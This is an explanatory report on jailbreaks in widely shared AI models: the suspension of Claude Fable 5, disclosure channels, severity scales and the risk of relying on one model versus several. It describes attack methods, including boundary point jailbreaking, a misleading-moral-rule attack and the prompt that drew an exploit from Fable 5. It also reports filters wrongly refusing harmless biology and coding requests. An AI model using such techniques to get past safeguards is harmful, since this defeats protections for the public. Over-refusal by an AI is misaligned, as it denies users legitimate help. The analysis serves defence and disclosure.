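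A shared filter that blocks too much can have equally widespread effects. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, whether users were asking about their own lab results or a dangerous virus. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic later rewrote the filter's constitution and retrained the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. This central change removed most of a problem that had affected all users, though professional drug researchers were still waiting for access. The filter that Anthropic built for Fable 5 after Amazon's report also flags more harmless coding requests than its predecessor did.

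Even a low error rate produces many mistaken refusals across a fleet. If the 10,000 companies send 10 million requests a day between them, a filter that refuses 0.05% of requests turns away 5,000 a day, and one that refuses 0.38% turns away 38,000. A company with unusual customers, such as a supplier of laboratory chemicals, may get far more than its share of these refusals and have no way to adjust the filter.

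### Weights that nobody can recall

A shared model can be repaired centrally only if someone controls the copies. F5 Labs (2026) writes that only closed models can truly be withdrawn or repaired after release. Anthropic did both in the summer of 2026, when it suspended Fable 5 for all users and then restored it with a new filter. According to the UK AI Security Institute, this can't work for downloaded weights because the defender no longer hosts them. The user can also switch off any separate filter and cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

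F5 Labs' rule needs qualifying because many companies rent open-weight models from a cloud service instead of running them themselves. The service can add a filter for all its customers, as Amazon did when it blocked prefill. This helps against prompt injection, since the agents the attacker wants to hijack are behind the filter. It does little against someone who wants a forbidden answer, because they can download the same model and run it without the filter.

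Developers of closed models can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months, and F5 Labs cites a more recent estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model is good at finding.

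### The software monoculture debate

Security researchers had the same argument about Microsoft Windows, which by one count ran on more than 97% of personal computers in the early 2000s. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that this dominance made most of the world's computers vulnerable to the same attack at the same time. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the machines they targeted were so alike.

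The report distinguishes between redundancy and diversity. A spare computer protects a business when the first one breaks down by chance, but if a worm can infect both, only different software helps. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to reduce society's dependence on Windows, starting with their own offices. The report was controversial, partly because the trade association that published it had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance. Geer said that because of the report he lost his job at a security company that did business with Microsoft, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

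*Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) compares software to farming, where a monoculture needs ever more energy and fertiliser. The comparison suits a shared AI model quite well, because its deployments are safe only while the developer keeps supplying filters, monitoring and constant retraining.

Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, still thought monocultures were dangerous when he wrote *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but he no longer thought diversity was much of a remedy. He noted that computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or about 1%. Running two systems also takes more expertise than running one, so a business may end up defending both badly. Two or three products provide far less diversity than the genes of a wild species, and each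 added product gives attackers another way in.

Schneier's point about local differences applies only partly to AI. Differences in system prompts, tools and filters can make an exploit that works on one company's agent fail on another's, but the strongest attacks in earlier tests worked regardless of the system prompt. His point about expertise applies better. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. Few of its customers could do that for one model of their own, let alone five.

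Systems can also be less diverse than they seem. In a 2014 blog post, Geer later extended his argument to encryption software that many otherwise different systems shared (summarised by chicksdaddy in *OpenSSL*, on the news site Slashdot). Similarly, a company might use five models that all sit behind one filter or descend from the same base model.

### One model or five?

Schneier's remaining objection is that a mix gives attackers more ways in. How much this matters depends on what the defender is afraid of. *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (Rich, 2010) describes the trade-off as a lower risk of one catastrophic failure in exchange for more points of failure. The size of the trade-off is easy to calculate.

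Suppose that any given model has a 10% chance of suffering a serious exploit in a year, and that such an exploit compromises every deployment of the model. A fleet can run on one model, or it can divide its deployments equally among five models whose failures are independent. The chance that exactly k of the five fall is

C(5, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of five.

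| Share of the fleet lost in a year | One shared model | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| 20% | – | 33% |
| 40% | – | 7.3% |
| 60% | – | 0.8% |
| 80% | – | 0.05% |
| All | 10% | 0.001% |

The expected loss is 10% of the fleet whether it runs on one model or five. Using five models instead of one reduces the chance of losing the whole fleet from one in ten to one in 100,000, but raises the chance that at least one model is compromised from 10% to 41%.

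An operator that can't tolerate a total failure should prefer the mix. A hospital group that uses agents to schedule operations could probably cope with losing a fifth of its agents, but not all of them. It could accept much weaker models in exchange for this protection. Even if each of the five had a 63% chance of being compromised, the chance of all five being compromised together would be only about 10%, the same as for the single model.

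The public should prefer the single model if one compromised model is enough to do the damage. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that will give them, so the relevant risk is the 41% chance that at least one of the five models is compromised in a year. To lower that to 10%, each of the five would need a yearly risk of about 2%. Some operators are in the same position. If all of a bank's agents can read the same customer database, hijacking a fifth of them exposes as much data as hijacking them all.

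The public doesn't get to choose one model, because dozens are on the market and a company that standardises on the safest one does not remove the others. The calculation therefore matters more to a government deciding whether to allow another badly defended model onto the market than to a government advising companies on which models to buy.

Real models also differ greatly in how hard they are to break. Suppose an operator runs all its agents on a model with a 1% yearly risk of compromise and considers moving half of them to a model with a 30% risk. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing everything falls from 1% to 0.3%, but the expected loss rises from 1% of the fleet to 15.5%. Few operators would choose that. Spreading one security team across several models could have a similar effect. If it raised the risk of each of the five models from 10% to 15%, the expected loss would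 also rise to 15%.

Diversity works better in layers, because an attacker has to get past every filter in a row but needs to break only one of several models deployed side by side. If each of two filters misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get through both. Cunningham and colleagues saw some of this benefit in their system. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it used less compute.

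### What transfer does to the case for a mix

The one-in-100,000 figure assumes that the five models fail independently, which they don't, because some exploits transfer between models. Suppose each model's yearly risk is still 10%, but part of that risk comes from exploits that work on all five at once.

| Share of each model's risk that comes from exploits that work on all five | At least one model falls | All five fall |
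|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.001% |
| A tenth | 39% | 1% |
| Half | 28% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If a tenth of the risk is shared, total failure is about 1,000 times as likely as with independent models. It is still only a tenth as likely as with one model, so the hospital group would have good reason to use a mix. If half the risk is shared, the mix only halves the chance of total failure, which may not justify the cost of running five models. The expected loss is 10% in all of these cases.

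When jailbreaks transfer between models, a mix of models looks less bad for the public because the chance that at least one is compromised goes down. That is not reassuring if the chance is lower because one jailbreak works on every model on the market.

How much risk models share depends on the models and the attack. In the prompt injection tests described earlier, strings built on a small Qwen model often worked on other Qwen models but hardly ever on Claude or GPT-5. Jailbreaks in ordinary prose have transferred more widely. F5 Labs describes an attack by Ying Su and colleagues that gives a model a misleading moral rule and asks it to judge an action by that rule alone. Across six models from five companies, its average success rate ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B to 91% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success meant a wrong moral judgement, not dangerous instructions, but a wrong judgement could matter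 a great deal when an agent decides on refunds or loans. A mix of vendors would offer little protection against that attack. Mixing also makes more work for an attacker, but only enough to deter him when each exploit is hard to find.

An operator can get part of the benefit of running several models by using the best-defended model for everything and keeping an unrelated one tested and ready. Attackers then have only one model to target at a time, and the operator can switch if the developer suspends that model or takes too long to repair it. A standby won't help against an exploit that does its damage before anyone notices.

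## What happens when a jailbreak is reported in a model that many people use?

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for all users three days after launching it, and every company that used the model needed a backup. The US government had heard about a jailbreak and issued an order that Anthropic saw no narrower way to obey. The response to this report left users without the model for more than 18 days, although there is no sign that an attacker ever used the jailbreak.

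### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government responded with export controls, which normally limit the technology that companies can supply to foreigners. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department.

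Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the directive did not require a general shutdown. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, so a company that had already tested its agent on Claude Opus 4.8 could go back to that model. Companies whose products needed Fable 5 had to wait.

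Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and by 30 June it had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so ordinary users get more wrongful refusals.

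Anthropic could disable every product built on Fable 5 in an evening, and later repair them all at once, because they all relied on a model it controlled. An attacker who wanted to disable them all would have had to reach each one before Anthropic noticed.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the fullest account of the government's side. Officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department issued its order after Anthropic failed to patch the flaw and take Fable 5 offline immediately. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner".

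Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from using those abilities. An official who learned that a trusted company had got past those safeguards might reasonably have worried about what else the same technique could unlock.

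On the day of the order, Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

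Anthropic also argues that the technique mostly unlocked things that Fable 5 didn't need to block. Its filters sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, which Anthropic has since published.

| Group | Examples | What Anthropic wants the filters to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until it can check who is asking |
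| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow |

The filters block some low-risk requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them should unlock little of use to an attacker. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June got only slightly past the filters.

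That account fits the vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit. Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk and wants Fable 5 to refuse requests in that group. So the filters missed something they should have stopped, even if an attacker could have got the same code from Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic published more technical evidence than the government did, going by CNAS's account, but it ran the comparisons itself and badly needed its product back. The comparisons also cover only what the technique produced in Amazon's tests, and it might be capable of more. Anthropic has some support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the same Commerce Department that issued the order. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

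Strong safeguards can still fail. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it searched in July.

CNAS expects more incidents like this one, partly because of boundary point jailbreaking. When a closed model refuses a request, an attacker can't tell how close the attempt came to working. The institute's method adds random distortions to harmful requests so that some get through, and uses the share that get through as a score for improving the attack while gradually removing the distortions. In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The export order for Fable 5 was the government's first for any AI model, so there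 was none for GPT-5.5. The two cases differ in other ways, but the severity of a jailbreak evidently did not determine the response on its own.

### When is a suspension worth it?

The disagreement is partly about how to act before anyone knows how bad a jailbreak is. Let p be the chance that it is as dangerous as officials fear, H the harm it would then do on each day that the model stays available, and C the daily cost of suspending the model. If a suspension would prevent all of that harm, it is worthwhile when

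pH > C

If p is 5%, the feared harm, H, has to be more than 20 times the loss caused by the suspension, C. C is large for a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But H could be large too if the jailbreak gave criminals the abilities of Mythos 5. Two people could agree on C and H and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks p is 1% and the other thinks it is 30%.

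Testing the jailbreak narrows the range for p, and a more limited response lowers C. CNAS lists several responses short of cutting off the public, including patching the jailbreak, strengthening safeguards generally, and limiting access to people whose identity the developer has verified. With identity checks in June, Anthropic could have obeyed the order and kept serving American users.

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce the jailbreak, try variants, test it on other companies' models and grade it before the government chose a response. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It objects that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers, because every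 safeguard in use has some narrow jailbreak.

### Why is a shared flaw hard to report?

Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners, and officials took its finding seriously. An independent researcher may struggle to get any answer, especially about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the channels available in August.

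| Company and subject | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open programme | No confidentiality agreement and no payment |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Confidential unless Anthropic consents, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, replies and findings |
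| Google | Feedback button or legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for safety reports | Automated reply to a report in October 2025 |
| Meta | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | – |

Both writers have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper built the 2025 template that worked on models from several companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Much of their evidence comes from their own experience, although the companies' published terms support their main complaints.

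A jailbreak that affects more companies is harder to report to all of them. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak for biological questions that works on Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and a Meta model. Anthropic will consider it only after she joins its bounty programme and signs a confidentiality agreement, and it is then unclear whether she is allowed to tell OpenAI about it. Google and Meta have no programme that accepts it, and SpaceXAI might not reply.

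Publishing the jailbreak would warn everyone, but it would also help attackers use it on any model that still had the flaw. Someone who waits to publish until every affected company has fixed the flaw has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose five companies each have an independent 80% chance of fixing it within three months. The chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If an affected model has open weights, waiting for every copy to be fixed means never publishing, because some people will keep running the old version.

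Security researchers have usually kept newly found flaws under embargo. They tell the affected companies privately, give them a few months to fix the flaw, and then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, but they object to agreements that have no end date and cover flaws the company has already repaired. Under such an agreement, customers may never learn that the model in their product had a universal jailbreak, or how long the repair took.

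People who report jailbreaks may also face legal risks, because testing a model for dangerous answers breaks most developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to take legal action against researchers who report security flaws, but it is unclear whether that promise covers jailbreaks when the company excludes them from its security programme.

### What the companies say

Google told researchers that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers reports made inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a thumbs-down button that had labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and sent no acknowledgement. They also found a form for illegal content, on which Google warned that it might do nothing. Neither had a place to explain a method that works on many requests.

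Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments support this claim, since a filter trained on imitations of one attack stopped most attacks of the same kind. Google's point may still hold for the weakness inside the model, which a filter hides but doesn't remove. But that is a poor reason to refuse the report, because a company can add a filter this week and work on better training over the next year.

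SpaceXAI excludes "model issues" from its bounty programme and asks researchers to report them by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed it a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions, and received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report anyway, since Grok 4 resisted his template much better in later tests than it had that autumn. But without an answer, a researcher can't tell whether a fix is under way and so can't choose a safe date to publish.

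Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason for silence. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a developer who records a danger creates evidence that a victim could later use in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave show that this incentive exists, but not that any company has ignored a report because of it. Silence caused by a small, overworked safety team would look much the same from outside.

Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5 is a considerable improvement. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak, publish it after agreeing on a date with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic set up the programme after the government's order but kept its stricter rules for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Another possible reason is that details of a biological jailbreak are more dangerous to release,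 but that would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, not the jailbreak's existence.

Companies also decide how serious each report is, usually by criteria that the researcher can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to understate how serious a successful jailbreak is. Gleave says that even when FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of these companies, reports a problem, they listen but dispute the severity and fix it on their own schedule. A frustrated researcher can post the jailbreak publicly or sell it, and Anthropic has warned that a lack of paid, legitimate channels encourages such sales.

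### Cyber Jailbreak Severity

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have drafted a common scale for cyber jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the scale was published on 3 July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is several times more serious than the one below.

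An assessor scores a jailbreak on four things and adds up the scores:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works for
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the method

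If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. An assessor can raise that level, for example when no fix will be ready soon, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. Before then, a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell would have given an attacker something very valuable. Finding it today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner already detects it, so the grade drops to CJS-0 even though the model has done the same thing.

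The Amazon finding is a useful test of the scale. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, other models could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did. In that case, the jailbreak added no capability, and the incident rates CJS-0 even though it took the model offline for 18 days.

If officials were right that the technique gave attackers some real advantage, the other three criteria would then count, and at least two of them could score high. Asking a model to fix flaws in some code takes little skill, and many people could come across the idea by accident. The method had also found several vulnerabilities, so its breadth would be above zero. The whole rating therefore depends on whether the technique gave attackers a real advantage, which Anthropic and the government disputed. The scale wouldn't have settled that dispute, but both sides could have used it to identify which test to run.

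Companies can underrate a shared jailbreak if they compare it with what attackers can already do using other models. Suppose one jailbreak works on five equally capable models from different companies. Each company could argue that the other four already give attackers the same help, and so rate the severity of its own flaw as zero. All five might then leave it unfixed. To avoid this, someone has to grade the jailbreak once for all five models, based on what attackers would lose if every company fixed it.

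The discoverability score has a similar weakness. It can understate the danger of a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret, because the jailbreak can score zero even if someone else could quickly reinvent it. Barton-Cooper's template, for example, combined ideas that were already public.

### Other rating systems

CNAS proposes four criteria. Like Anthropic, it considers how many people can obtain a jailbreak, how widely it works and how dangerous the unlocked material is. The fourth criterion, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. Depth matters for cyberattacks, which often take many steps. Unlike CJS, which covers only cyberattacks, the CNAS criteria could also apply to biological or chemical weapons.

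In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira reported that it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and that it resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Amazon finding would get mixed marks. According to Anthropic's evidence, it provided no capability gain and was narrow in scope, but it was very easy to use. A system that averaged the three scores could rate a harmless trick as moderately serious, which is a good argument for Anthropic's rule that scoring stops when there is no capability gain.

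Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from two decades of scoring software flaws. One is that assessors using the same scale can still score the same flaw differently. Microsoft rated EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it only as high. With jailbreaks, assessors also have to agree on what other models can do, which can change within weeks.

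### Sending one report to every company

A common scale is more useful if the companies also receive the same reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start with changes each can make alone: accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, and let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms once it is fixed or a deadline has passed. Confidentiality agreements should also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies. An independent expert could hear appeals over grading, and if a company overruled that expert, the decision would appear in published statistics.

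A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse. The researcher with the biological jailbreak would send it one report. Its staff would check who she was, grade the jailbreak, and notify all five companies and the relevant governments on the same day. The companies would have a limited time to fix it and could share training data for their filters. Afterwards she could publish her work and collect a bounty jointly funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model and how long the repairs took.

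The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. A researcher who uses it no longer has to find five separate contacts, but the tool can't make the companies reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage and dependent on the companies' cooperation.

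Companies have adopted these ideas unevenly. Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5 is running, and the company has promised to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum has had an agreement since March 2025 that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but outsiders can't see how often they do. CJS is still an early draft, and the Forum's rating system is a proposal.

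CERT/CC's 2025 warning about the Inception jailbreak listed seven vendors but included a statement from only one, which suggests how much coordination is possible without the companies' help.
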